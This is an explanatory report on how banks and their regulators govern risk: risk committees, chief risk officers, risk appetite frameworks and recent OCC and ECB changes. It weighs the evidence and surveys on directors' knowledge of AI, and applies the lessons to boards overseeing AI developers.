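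It is also not certain that risk managers caused the difference. A bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others did, as they should have if banks learned from experience. Their scores remained lower in the years that followed. This suggests that some banks have a lasting attitude to risk that shapes both what they invest in and how much authority they give risk managers. Further tests indicated that shifts in attitude could not explain the whole link, but Ellul and Yerramilli say the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

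By 2008 all the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so merely having one cannot explain why some banks fared better than others in the crisis. The officer's rank and pay still varied, and other studies also suggest that authority matters. Grace and colleagues found that insurers gained value when a dedicated risk manager reported to the board or the chief executive. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. This fits the theory that directors need a source of information the chief executive does not control. But the same selection problem applies, because a board that insists on hearing from the risk officer directly is probably more careful in other ways.

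### What happened when the law required risk committees

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gave researchers a way to reduce this problem. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already met these requirements, but others had to make changes whether or not they saw any use for them.

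Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, compared the two groups before and after the change. Suppose daily share price movements shrank from 3% to 2% at the banks the law forced to act, and from 2.8% to 1.8% at the banks that had already acted. Both would have fallen by one percentage point, so the fall could not be attributed to the new committees. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks a little above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks a little below it, which were not required to have a committee.

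They ran 120 versions of these tests with data from 2005 to 2018, using five measures of risk that included share price volatility, tail risk and bad loans. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that 3% of the tests showed significantly lower risk, 14% showed significantly higher risk and 83% showed no significant difference. By the usual standard, chance alone produces a significant result in about one test in 20, and half of those would show lower risk, so about 2.5% of tests would show lower risk even if the committees had no effect. The 14% is more than chance would predict, but the tests overlap so heavily that it is weak evidence of harm. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to make the second comparison for chief risk officers.

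Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, asked whether risk committees work better at banks that want them. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in their sample with more than $10 billion of assets had a risk committee. Those banks did not have less volatile share prices, higher share returns or fewer bad loans during the financial crisis, although with only 77 observations the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. From 2003 to 2018, banks that the law forced to create a committee again showed no reduction in risk. Banks that had created one voluntarily had lower tail risk but more volatile share prices overall. Within this voluntary group, banks whose committees had more expertise in risk also had fewer bad loans and earned higher returns for the risk they took.

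The finding about volunteers may depend on choices about data and method that reasonable researchers could make differently. In the 2021 version of the paper, which used a larger sample of banks over the same years, Stulz and colleagues found no significant change in risk in either group.

Stulz and colleagues do not consider it a failure that risk did not fall. In their view, a board that serves shareholders wants the bank to take the right amount of risk for them, which may be more than it takes now. A committee that gives directors better information may make them comfortable with more risk. They call risk excessive when it does not adequately reward the bank's shareholders, whereas Congress was worried about damage to everyone else. A law that required AI developers to set up risk committees could likewise fail to reduce the risk to people other than shareholders.

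### Evidence about risk appetites, and Power's critique

The most direct test of risk appetites is Gontarek and Belghitar's *Risk governance* (2018), which studied American bank holding companies as they adopted stricter standards of risk governance after regulators intervened. It found that board-level risk appetite practices had a "profound association" with both performance and tail risk. This is encouraging because it concerns what boards do about risk appetite, while most studies can observe only a job title or a committee. But the association may not be causal, because banks that took the new standards seriously may have had better managers or may have been retreating from risky business anyway. The experience with Dodd-Frank shows that a benefit can disappear when researchers look at banks that were forced to change.

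Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that a shallow idea of risk appetite was part of what went wrong before the financial crisis. Companies treated appetite as a fixed target and ERM as a thermostat that would hold risk at that level. Power thought that an organisation's real willingness to take risks comes from continuing arguments among people with different values and incentives, and that a single approved figure conceals those arguments.

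Power also thought that ERM had come to reward documentation. Staff produced a trail of evidence for auditors and regulators, but a company could have a complete trail without understanding its most important risks. Each company's system also covered only that company, so none showed how trouble at one bank would spread to the rest. Power wanted boards to keep using risk appetite, but to treat it as an ongoing discussion about values as well as numbers.

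Ellul and Yerramilli's results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of this critique. They considered the possibility that banks appoint powerless risk managers just to satisfy supervisors. If every bank did this, the strength of a bank's risk management should have no connection with its tail risk, but they found one. However, their score combines rank, pay, experience and activity, and doesn't measure paperwork. Power could accept their findings and still hold that the documents themselves achieved little.

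Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees for more than an hour each. They concluded that the committees actively monitored management and did not simply approve its proposals, though chairs have an obvious reason to describe their own committees favourably. The chairs stressed how much they relied on direct access to senior risk staff. They also said that tasks required by regulators took up much of their agenda, which the researchers concluded left less time for monitoring and advice. This complaint is close to Power's, but the chairs were describing a burden on committees they considered useful, whereas Power doubted whether the system as a whole was useful.

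Comparing companies one at a time cannot answer Power's point about the connections between them. If every bank stays within its own risk appetite by selling the same assets at the first sign of trouble, prices may collapse and all the banks may lose money. A similar problem could arise if many companies relied on the same AI model. Each board might accept the risk of an occasional fault without knowing that the fault would affect hundreds of other companies at the same time.

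### Why the studies say little about disasters

Rare events are hard to study because even a large sample may contain few of them. Suppose a disaster strikes one company in a thousand each year. A study of 100 companies over ten years would record one disaster on average, with a 37% chance of recording none. If ERM halved the risk at every company, the chance of recording none would rise to 61%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only about 1.65 times as likely if ERM worked that well as if it did nothing.

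To have an 80% chance of detecting that ERM had halved the risk, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 90,000 company-years of data, divided equally between companies with and without ERM. If there were ten AI developers in the world, they would take 9,000 years to produce that much data.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that disasters hit companies independently. Ellul and Yerramilli's sample of 72 banks over 16 years contains at most 1,152 bank-years, but the financial crisis hit most of those banks at the same time, so as evidence about collapses, the data are closer to one large event than to a thousand separate trials.

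Researchers therefore use more frequent events as substitutes, such as bad days on the stock market. This works only if small losses and very large ones have similar causes. At a bank they often do, since risky loans can cause both. But a bank can also earn steady profits for years by insuring others against an unlikely event, and its shares may look safe until the event occurs. At an AI developer the connection could be weaker still. Its record of service outages and wrong chatbot answers may reveal almost nothing about whether one of its models could help someone build a weapon. Its share price would reflect harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors expected the company to pay for it.

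A board can still find out whether people respect its limits, because breaches are more common than disasters. It can track how often staff crossed a limit, how long directors took to hear about it, and how often the company stopped work as a result. A good record on all of these would show that the limit constrains the company, but not that it is strict enough to prevent a disaster.

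## What directors know about AI

Before a board can count breaches of a limit on AI, someone has to find out where the company uses AI. In 2025 few boards had checked. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American association for board members, listed several oversight activities and asked which of them respondents' boards had performed. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, report these results from 211 respondents at public companies:

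| Activity | Share of boards |
|---|---|
| Set aside meeting time to discuss AI | 62% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | Just under 25% |
| Assessed how AI might disrupt the company | 23% |
| Audited where the company uses AI | 21% |
| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | 11% |

Most boards had talked about AI, but only about one in five had looked for it inside the company. Neglect does not explain all the low figures. Managers may keep a list of AI systems that the board never asked to see, and a board that approves the whole technology budget may see no reason to vote on AI separately. Even with a random sample of 211, the 21% could be off by five or six points either way, and directors who answer a professional association's questionnaire are probably more diligent than average.

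Board discussion of AI is often irregular too. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a press release about a survey of 772 directors and executives, reports that about a quarter of boards discuss AI at every meeting. Protiviti, a consulting firm, adds that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI get better returns from it, although companies that are doing well with AI also have more to discuss.

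### Whether directors think they know enough

Articles about boards and AI often report that two-thirds of directors say their boards know too little about AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* credits the figure to the accounting firm EY, while a blog post by Currier quotes an Axios article that credits the consulting firm McKinsey. The figure appears to come from Deloitte, another accounting firm. Marks, Abrash and Probst (2025) report in *Governance of AI* that 66% of Deloitte's respondents said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79% in the previous survey, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45%.

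Deloitte's *Progress on AI in the boardroom but room to accelerate* describes the respondents as 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, so some of the 66% were executives giving their opinion of the directors who supervise them.

The most recent large survey of directors' own views is the accounting firm PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September. PwC asked about 600 directors of American public companies which skills their board as a whole needed to strengthen, letting them choose up to three, and 71% chose AI. A director on a well-informed board could reasonably choose AI because the subject changes so fast, so the result is closer to a list of priorities than a measure of ignorance. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) cites the same 71% as directors who say AI is the capability "most in need of strengthening", although the survey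 did not ask them which skill needed it most.

The same directors do not seem in a hurry to recruit specialists. When evaluating board candidates, 81% consider fit with the board's culture very important, and 27% say this about specialised expertise in subjects such as AI or cybersecurity.

A survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) is more favorable to directors. *BCG survey finds 61% of CEOs say boards are rushing AI transformation* (2026) reports that three-quarters of 274 board members rated their own knowledge of AI as adequate. Nearly 40% of the 351 chief executives surveyed disagreed. These results may be compatible with Deloitte's, since someone with limited knowledge may still consider it adequate for a director's job. The chief executives are not neutral judges either, because most of them thought their boards were pushing AI too fast, and that disagreement could easily have led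 them to underrate the directors' knowledge.

### What these surveys can show

People tend to rate a board more highly when they sit on it. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) reports a survey of 523 senior executives by PwC and the Conference Board, a business research group. Overall, 41% rated their board "good" or "excellent". The figure was 95% among executives who sat on the board themselves, and it fell steadily as contact with the board decreased, to 17% among those who rarely dealt with it. PwC suggests that executives closest to the board have a more nuanced view of it, which may be true, but those who sat on the board were also rating themselves.

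Self-reports still have some value. Directors who admit that their board lacks skills are more believable than directors who praise it, because the admission does them no credit. A change in the answers to the same question, such as Deloitte's fall from 79% to 66%, is also more informative than either figure alone, although different people may have answered each time. But the firms that conduct most of these surveys choose the questions and the headline, and they benefit from a gap in directors' knowledge because they sell advice, training or software to boards. None of the surveys tested directors, so they measure how confident people are in a board's knowledge rather than what any director knows.

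In March and April 2026, Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and lawyers, surveyed people who mostly organise board meetings and do not sit on boards. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports that 77% of the public companies that answered had used briefings by managers to improve their directors' grasp of AI in the previous six months, while only 26% had brought in outside experts. The question drew only 69 answers, but the difference is large. Most boards are learning about AI from the people whose use of it they oversee. Sandlin and colleagues warn against this kind of "circular governance", in which managers end up setting the terms of their own supervision.

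Nearly a third of the executives in PwC's survey said management could be more open with the board about key risks and challenges. NACD's newer survey of 192 respondents also found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need (NACD, 2026).

### What companies disclose

Company filings avoid some of these problems, because anyone can check what a company has written. Researchers have counted how many large American companies mention AI when describing their directors or committees. EY's *Proxy season review 2026* (2026) covers the S&P 500. An earlier EY count, which Cybersecurity Dive reported in October 2025, covers the Fortune 100, the largest companies by revenue. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), from ISS, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, covers more than 3,000 companies of all sizes.

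| Count | What companies disclosed | Latest share | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, S&P 500 | At least one director with AI experience | 37% (2026) | 11% (2022) |
| Cybersecurity Dive, Fortune 100 | AI as a focus of board oversight | 48% (2025) | 16% (2024) |
| Cybersecurity Dive, Fortune 100 | A board committee responsible for AI | About 40% (2025) | About 10% (2024) |
| ISS, 3,048 companies | Board oversight of AI | 8% (2026) | Not given |

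The Fortune 100 figures are based on 80 companies (Morrison, 2025, *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*). The gap between 48% and 8% probably reflects company size more than anything else. The largest companies have more staff to write disclosures and more investors asking for them, and some may also supervise AI more closely. These disclosures are voluntary, so a company that discloses nothing may still have a diligent board.

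Part of the rise from 11% to 37% is likely due to companies describing the same directors differently. Boards replace their members slowly, and EY observes that companies are responding to investors by highlighting their current directors' experience. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) cites a survey by Glass Lewis, another adviser to investors, in which 65% of American investors wanted companies to disclose the board's role in overseeing AI. A company can satisfy these investors by adding a line to a director's biography.

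Even if their disclosures are taken at face value, few directors have AI experience. EY found it listed for 5% of S&P 500 directors. A typical board has about 11 directors, so that is roughly one such director for every two companies, and a board that has any will usually have one or two. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* puts the share of directors with AI expertise at under 3%, using filings up to December 2025 and presumably a stricter definition. Companies have been much quicker to warn investors about AI than to find directors who know about it. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% to 83% over the two years to 2025.

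### Policies without an appetite

There appears to be no published count of boards that have approved a risk appetite for AI. The closest figures cover policies and principles, which are common but often serve a different purpose. In a survey of American directors, KPMG's *Boardroom lens on generative AI* (2025) found that "responsible-use policies" were the most common tool for governing AI, with recognised risk frameworks a distant second. A responsible-use policy might bar employees from pasting customer data into a public chatbot, but it would not specify how many wrong answers the company's own chatbot may give before someone has to switch it off.

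Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarises a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, which similarly found that many companies have formal AI principles but apply them unevenly. The *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* post proposes a "risk budget", which is closer to a risk appetite. The board would sort uses of AI into green, yellow and red, name an executive accountable for each high-impact system, and be told whenever staff deployed AI for a forbidden purpose. The post, written in part by professional board advisers, says few boards receive such reports today.

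NACD's figure of 21% makes that easy to believe. If no one has made an inventory of the company's AI systems, directors can approve a list of forbidden uses but cannot know whether the company is already engaged in one. A board that wants to set an AI risk appetite would do well to commission the inventory first.

### Would experts on the board help?

Boards could appoint directors who understand AI, but that expertise may not make them more cautious. Banks appointed directors who understood finance before 2008, with worrying results.

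Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, compared American banks by how many of their independent directors had a background in finance. Banks with more of these directors took more risk before the financial crisis, as measured by their balance sheets and share prices. There was weak evidence that they did better than other banks in the good years, and strong evidence that they did worse in the crisis.

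Minton and colleagues think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time, which fits the economics of limited liability. An expert can help a board get closer to what shareholders want, and at a bank in 2006 that may have meant more mortgage securities. Minton and colleagues also tested whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything, and concluded that this did not account for their results.

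The study does not prove that experts caused the risk-taking. A bank that already planned to expand into complicated securities had good reason to recruit directors who understood them.

The kind of expertise directors have may matter more than the amount. The expertise on bank risk committees that Stulz and colleagues linked to fewer bad loans was specifically expertise in risk. Financial experts include both people who have spent their careers selling mortgage securities and people who have spent them working out how those securities fail. Directors with AI experience differ in the same way. One who built a successful AI product may know exactly how the technology works and be inclined to release more of it, while one who has investigated failures or tested models for dangerous abilities may ask different questions. Counts of directors with "AI experience" don't distinguish between them.

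Training can also make directors want either more AI or better controls on it. Sandlin and colleagues describe one board that watched demonstrations of its own company's AI, a competitor's and one from a neighbouring industry. The directors saw that competitors were already using AI, which "created urgency", and they probably came away wanting more of it. At another company, directors worked through a simulated lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system and discovered gaps in the company's procedures, which probably left them wanting better controls.

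Directors also need information about the company to use their expertise. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examined how outside directors perform when that information is easy or hard to get. Like the Dodd-Frank studies, it used a change in the law to reduce the selection problem. New American rules from around the time of the Enron accounting scandal required independent directors on audit committees. Some companies already complied in 2000, so Duchin and colleagues could estimate outside directors' effect on performance from the changes at companies that did not.

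The study judged how hard it is for outside directors to learn about a company by looking at stock market analysts, who are also outsiders trying to understand it. If many analysts follow a company, agree with one another and forecast its earnings accurately, an outside director can probably learn about it easily. If few follow it, or their forecasts are scattered and wrong, learning about it is hard. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and damaged it at those that were hard. An average over all companies would have hidden this, because the gains and losses partly cancel out.

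This is better evidence of cause and effect than the study of bank experts, but it is about independence rather than expertise, and shareholder returns rather than safety. It suggests that a company whose AI is hard to understand would gain little from adding outside generalists to its board. An AI specialist might do better, because a specialist can understand technical evaluations that a generalist can't, but has little advantage if the company doesn't share them. The analysts' forecasts may also be a poor guide to how well outsiders understand an AI developer, because analysts could predict its revenue to within a few per cent without knowing what its next model can do.

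If a board has only one AI specialist, the other directors may stop studying the subject and defer to that person. Sandlin and colleagues say boards should not rely on one director's expertise. To reduce that reliance, the whole board could decide how much harm it would accept, which is a question of values that every director is competent to answer. The specialist would then mainly judge whether managers' measurements can show that the company is within that limit.

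### Directors who use AI themselves

Directors may not need a specialist if they can ask an AI model. Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that AI is starting to narrow the gap between what directors and managers know, because it gives part-time directors analytical abilities that only management used to have. In time, investors and courts might expect directors to catch anything these tools could have found. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards.

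Nobody seems to know how many directors use AI for board work. OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, found that 92% of directors in its survey did. PwC found that 40% used it in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. OnBoard's respondents may be unusually keen on technology, and "board work" covers more than oversight. In the Deloitte survey, 71% of respondents could not say whether their directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months. This is perhaps the most worrying of the three findings, since directors may be putting confidential papers into tools the company has not approved. About half of the public companies had no policy on directors' use of AI.

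*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) collects examples of how directors use AI. Most use it to summarise board papers. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director uses it to argue against every deal, which spares colleagues an awkward job. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, describes a director who now asks questions they would never have asked before.

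These benefits are real, particularly for directors with several hundred pages to read before a meeting, but managers still decide what information most directors receive. Suppose the payment company has had 80 minutes of outage and its engineers expect 60 more, while the board paper says that service has been "broadly stable". An AI model that summarises the paper will repeat that description. A good model may point out that the paper gives no figures, and the director can then ask for them. But the model can discover that the company is on course to exceed its two-hour limit only if the board gives it access to the outage log and the engineers' forecast.

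Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if boards rely on a tool few of them fully understand. He said people assume it is impartial, but asked, "How can you test what an algorithm tells you is right?" A director who has read a fluent two-page summary may feel ready to approve a risk limit without being able to explain what it measures. In PwC's survey, 35% of directors put overreliance on AI and weakened human judgement among their main worries about AI. But only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey expected directors to check AI outputs for accuracy or have a person review them.

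Directors can partly answer Freebairn's question by giving the tool old board papers from before a known failure and checking whether it flags the warning signs, or by comparing its summary of one report with the full text. They also rely on lawyers and auditors whose work they could not do themselves, and judge them partly by their record. But lawyers and auditors can be sued for bad advice and are supposed to be independent of management. At an AI developer, the most convenient tool would often be the company's own model, and a board that used it to review evidence about that model's safety would be relying on the model it was trying to assess.

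## How financial regulators require boards to set a risk appetite

Bank directors also depend on information from the people they supervise. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have tried to make this dependence less dangerous by requiring boards to approve a risk appetite, specifying who must report to the directors, and sending examiners to check compliance.

The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of bank regulators from several countries, concluded in 2009 that some boards and senior managers had failed to set, measure and keep to an acceptable level of risk. In 2010 it examined the risk appetite frameworks that banks were starting to build and the computer systems behind them. In October 2011 the Financial Stability Board noted that frameworks that both banks and supervisors could measure and act on were still not widespread. After reviewing how financial institutions governed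 risk, it recommended in February 2013 common definitions and guidance on what an effective framework should contain, and it published principles for such frameworks that November.

### From one total to many limits

Under the principles, a risk appetite statement should record the assumptions behind the bank's business plan and cover both normal and bad economic conditions. It should also measure losses so that managers can divide the total among business lines and add it back up. Otherwise, directors could approve a total that managers don't know how to apply.

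Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital (its assets minus its debts) and regulators require it to keep at least $8 billion. Its risk capacity is $4 billion, the amount it can lose before breaching the requirement. The board decides that the bank should lose no more than $3 billion in a severe recession. Managers then estimate what share of each kind of loan would default in such a recession, and divide the $3 billion among them.

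| Business line or risk | Share of the $3 billion | Estimated loss rate in the recession | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $1.4 billion | 3.5% | $40 billion of loans |
| Business loans | $900 million | 6% | $15 billion of loans |
| Credit cards | $400 million | 10% | $4 billion of balances |
| Fraud, outages and fines | $300 million | No reliable estimate | No obvious equivalent |

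The head of mortgages can follow the board's decision by keeping the loans under $40 billion, without thinking about capital. Lending $44 billion would add $140 million to the losses in a recession. The FSB would allow this as long as the bank stayed within its overall appetite. For example, the bank could cut its business loans by about $2.3 billion or use part of a limit that another unit did not need.

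The limits depend on estimated loss rates, which could be too low. If mortgages lost 7% instead of 3.5%, a bank that had kept to every limit could lose $2.8 billion on mortgages and $4.4 billion in total, which would take it below the regulatory minimum. The FSB therefore wants banks to test their limits against bad scenarios and to consider how losses in different business lines might compound each other. It also wants limits on concentrations, such as loans to one borrower, industry or country. Banks may look at their competitors' limits but should not simply copy them, nor should they adopt the regulatory minimum as their own limit.

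The last row of the table is harder to use. The bank can set aside $300 million for fraud, outages and fines, but the head of technology cannot work out from that sum how many software updates to allow.

### Who must act on a breach

The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer turn the board's statement into limits. Heads of business lines have to monitor their own limits and promptly report breaches to the chief risk officer, who also monitors the limits independently. If a breach could take the bank outside its risk appetite, the chief risk officer must promptly tell the board and the chief executive. The chief executive also needs a policy for notifying the supervisor about serious breaches. The board then has to discuss the breach and make sure managers deal with it. Internal auditors check whether all this happens and whether the bank's methods of measuring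 risk are adequate.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, turned similar duties into more detailed "heightened standards", citing the FSB's review and principles when it adopted them (OCC, 2014). In the version that the OCC (2023) applied to banks with at least $50 billion of assets, the board or its risk committee approves the risk appetite statement at least once a year and, at least every quarter, receives a report comparing the bank's risks with its appetite. The bank must sort breaches by severity and decide in advance when to inform the board and the OCC. It must also explain in writing how it will resolve each breach, and impose consequences that reflect the size and frequency of breaches.

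The standards also try to stop a chief executive from keeping bad news from the board. The chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the directors, who approve that person's appointment, removal and pay. Risk staff must tell the directors about significant cases in which they disagree with the chief executive about a risk or the chief executive is not following the framework. A chief executive who wanted to keep the directors uninformed would therefore need the chief risk executive to stay silent too.

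This protection is far from complete. The chief risk executive still ranks one level below the chief executive and works with them every day. The standards also call for only two independent directors, who could easily be a minority of the board.

### How regulators enforce the principles

The FSB cannot force a bank to follow its principles, so their effect depends on national and European regulators. The OCC issued its standards under a law that lets it take enforcement action against banks that fall short. Australia's financial regulator issued a binding standard, CPS 220, which took effect in 2015. The standard required the boards of banks and insurers to approve a maximum level for each material risk and make a yearly declaration to the regulator about their risk management.

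The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, set out its expectations in a statement that is not legally binding, though the law behind it is. The ECB's annual assessment of each bank covers governance and can lead to formal demands. According to Deloitte's *Fixing the foundations*, the ECB has become more willing to impose periodic penalty payments on banks that are slow to fix problems. A bank can therefore choose a different method from the one the ECB recommends, but it cannot safely ignore a weakness the ECB has found.

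### Which risks banks could limit

In 2015 the ECB reviewed 113 banks. Its supervisors read board papers and minutes, met people in key positions and observed one or two board meetings. The ECB's *SSM supervisory statement on governance and risk appetite* (2016) reports that 12% of the banks were still developing a risk appetite framework and that about 30% had developed theirs within the previous 18 months. It concludes that most of the banks were still far from international best practice, more than seven years after the financial crisis.

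Some frameworks left out material risks, and many of the gaps were outside lending and trading. The ECB asked banks to cover compliance, reputation, technology, legal and conduct risk more explicitly. Conduct risk is the danger that a bank's staff will mistreat customers or manipulate markets. Where banks could not quantify one of these risks, the ECB wanted at least a statement in words.

Credit, market and liquidity risks are easier to limit than misconduct because a bank can control its exposure before it loses any money. It can add up its loans every evening and refuse the next one, sell part of a holding, or keep more cash. But a bank does not choose how many customers its staff mislead, and it may find out only when complaints arrive months later. A large bank will always have some misconduct, so if its directors declared no appetite for it, the bank would be in breach immediately.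 The directors would still have to decide how much misconduct should make them close a product or replace its manager.

Technology risk is somewhere in between. A bank can count minutes of outage or overdue security updates, and tell staff to act when the count gets too high. But a good record on these measures does not rule out a kind of failure the bank has never had. The American standards similarly call for numerical limits on earnings, capital and liquidity, but for risks that are difficult to quantify, they call for a description of how the bank will assess and accept them.

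Banks also had trouble with the risks that are easier to measure. The ECB found that some limits were set at the wrong level to control risk-taking and that limits on concentrations were missing. Some banks had a weak procedure for escalating breaches, or no defined procedure at all. Some could not combine data from different parts of the business well enough to report breaches properly, and even a precise lending limit does little good if a bank is slow to work out how much it has lent.

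The most useful frameworks affected decisions before anyone took a risk. At some banks, managers settled the boundaries of the risk appetite before setting the commercial targets in the annual budget. Managers who set the targets first will be tempted to choose whatever risk appetite makes those targets possible. The ECB wanted most banks to link their risk appetite more closely to decisions about strategy, budgets and pay. It also recommended warning levels below the limits, and suggested showing the board 20 to 30 measures, depending on the bank's size and complexity. That is a lot for part-time directors to follow, but a shorter list might hide an important risk inside an average.

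Most of the banks also needed better debate in the boardroom. In some cases meetings were too short or too rare, papers arrived late, or one person dominated the discussion. A decade later, the ECB's 2025 assessments gave banks their best average overall score since 2016 but still found weaknesses in boards' effectiveness, risk culture and risk data, according to a summary by the consulting firm iason (2026).

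These findings are better evidence about boards than surveys of directors, because supervisors observed some of the meetings and read the papers. However, the ECB compared banks with its own idea of good practice and did not test whether banks with better frameworks later lost less money. Statistical studies of risk committees have found mixed results on that question.

### Narrower rules in 2025 and 2026

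American regulators have begun to retreat from this kind of supervision. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion of assets to $700 billion. The number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight, and the number of banking groups from 31 to five. The OCC argued that the standards were so prescriptive that only the largest and most complex banks might justify the burden. It said other banks could design frameworks that suited them, and their directors would have more time to oversee strategy, major risks and senior managers.

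The OCC would keep the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex or unusually risky operations, but it expects to use that power only in extraordinary circumstances. It also asked whether it should revise the requirement for a risk appetite statement or rescind the standards. As of early September 2026, the OCC (2026) had not listed the change among its final rules for the year.

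A broader change has already taken effect. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule that limits when examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank must address. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that examiners may issue one if a bank has broken a banking law. Otherwise, the bank's conduct must be imprudent by generally accepted standards and must also have caused or threaten material financial harm to the bank, or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can still raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations", but do not require or expect managers to show these to the board.

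The rule has applied since 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

Suppose a trading desk repeatedly exceeds a small limit without telling the board, but makes money each time. Examiners could not issue a formal criticism just because the desk had ignored the bank's risk appetite. Unless the desk had broken a law, they would need grounds for expecting the practice to cause material financial harm. They might find them, since traders who ignore small limits may ignore larger ones, and the rule lowers the threshold for material harm as a bank's risks increase. But examiners have to make that case, and they may have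 less time to do so because the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, is limiting how many days they can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

The OCC has also rescinded its guidelines on how large banks should plan their recovery from severe stress. The OCC (2023) described these plans as including triggers, and said managers "should always" escalate a breach to senior management or the board. Banks can still keep such triggers, and many probably will.

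In Europe the changes are milder. The ECB (2026) announced in June that it had discontinued about 40 of the roughly 130 supervisory publications it reviewed. It had been drafting a guide on governance and risk culture to replace the 2016 statement, but will now publish a report of good practices in early 2027. *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (Elderson, 2026) reports that the draft had attracted more than 1,000 comments. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, writes that when a bank departs from a guide, supervisors should discuss the underlying risk rather than react to the departure itself. Under draft guidelines from the European Banking Authority, each board member and senior manager would have a documented statement of their duties. European regulators may therefore specify less about how a bank governs risk while making it clearer who is accountable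 if it does so badly.

### Should regulators wait for financial harm?

To support its proposal, the OCC cited testimony that Jeremy Newell gave to Congress after several American banks failed in 2023. Newell said that supervision had become "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" and neglected banks' financial condition. This resembles Michael Power's complaint that risk management had come to reward documentation. Examiners who spend time on the wording of a risk appetite statement have less time to assess what would happen to the bank if interest rates rose.

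Elderson, by contrast, calls bad governance "often the earliest and most reliable warning sign" that a bank is in trouble. He argues that weak governance lets risks grow unchecked until they damage the bank's capital. The two sides disagree about whether poor procedures predict losses well enough for supervisors to act on them before other evidence of danger appears. Neither the OCC's proposal nor Elderson's article includes data that would settle this.

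A bank's supervisor can reasonably wait for financial evidence, because loans often go bad over months and the bank's capital gives the supervisor some time to respond. The first clear evidence of a severe AI risk might be the disaster itself, and the developer's accounts might look excellent until then. A supervisor of AI developers who could act only when a developer's finances were threatened would therefore miss much of the danger.

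### What banks have that AI developers lack

Banks have long records of losses, so they can compare this year's defaults with last year's forecast and use data from earlier recessions to estimate losses in the next one. These estimates can fail badly when conditions change, but banks can correct them as new losses are recorded. AI developers have similar records for outages, wrong answers and some kinds of misuse, but not for catastrophes. Their models also change so quickly that several safe years with older models may provide little evidence about a new one.

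Banks can measure their risks in a common unit, capital. The ECB found that some of the more advanced frameworks measured every risk by the losses it would cause under stress, which the bank could then allocate to its businesses. An AI developer could measure its own losses from refunds, lawsuits and lost sales in the same way, but that would leave out what outsiders could lose. To compare the risks of a cyberattack and a biological weapon in a single unit, such as expected deaths, directors would need probabilities that nobody can estimate well. They might do better to set a separate limit for each danger.

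Capital requirements also restrict what a bank's board can decide. Regulators set the minimum amount of capital, and directors choose their risk appetite within that constraint. Depositors have not agreed to the risks the bank takes, but a public authority has limited those risks on their behalf and usually insures their deposits up to a set amount. AI developers do not appear to face a comparable requirement to hold capital in proportion to the harm they could do to outsiders. A developer's board that sets a limit on severe risk may therefore be deciding both the maximum acceptable risk to outsiders and the company's own risk appetite within that maximum.

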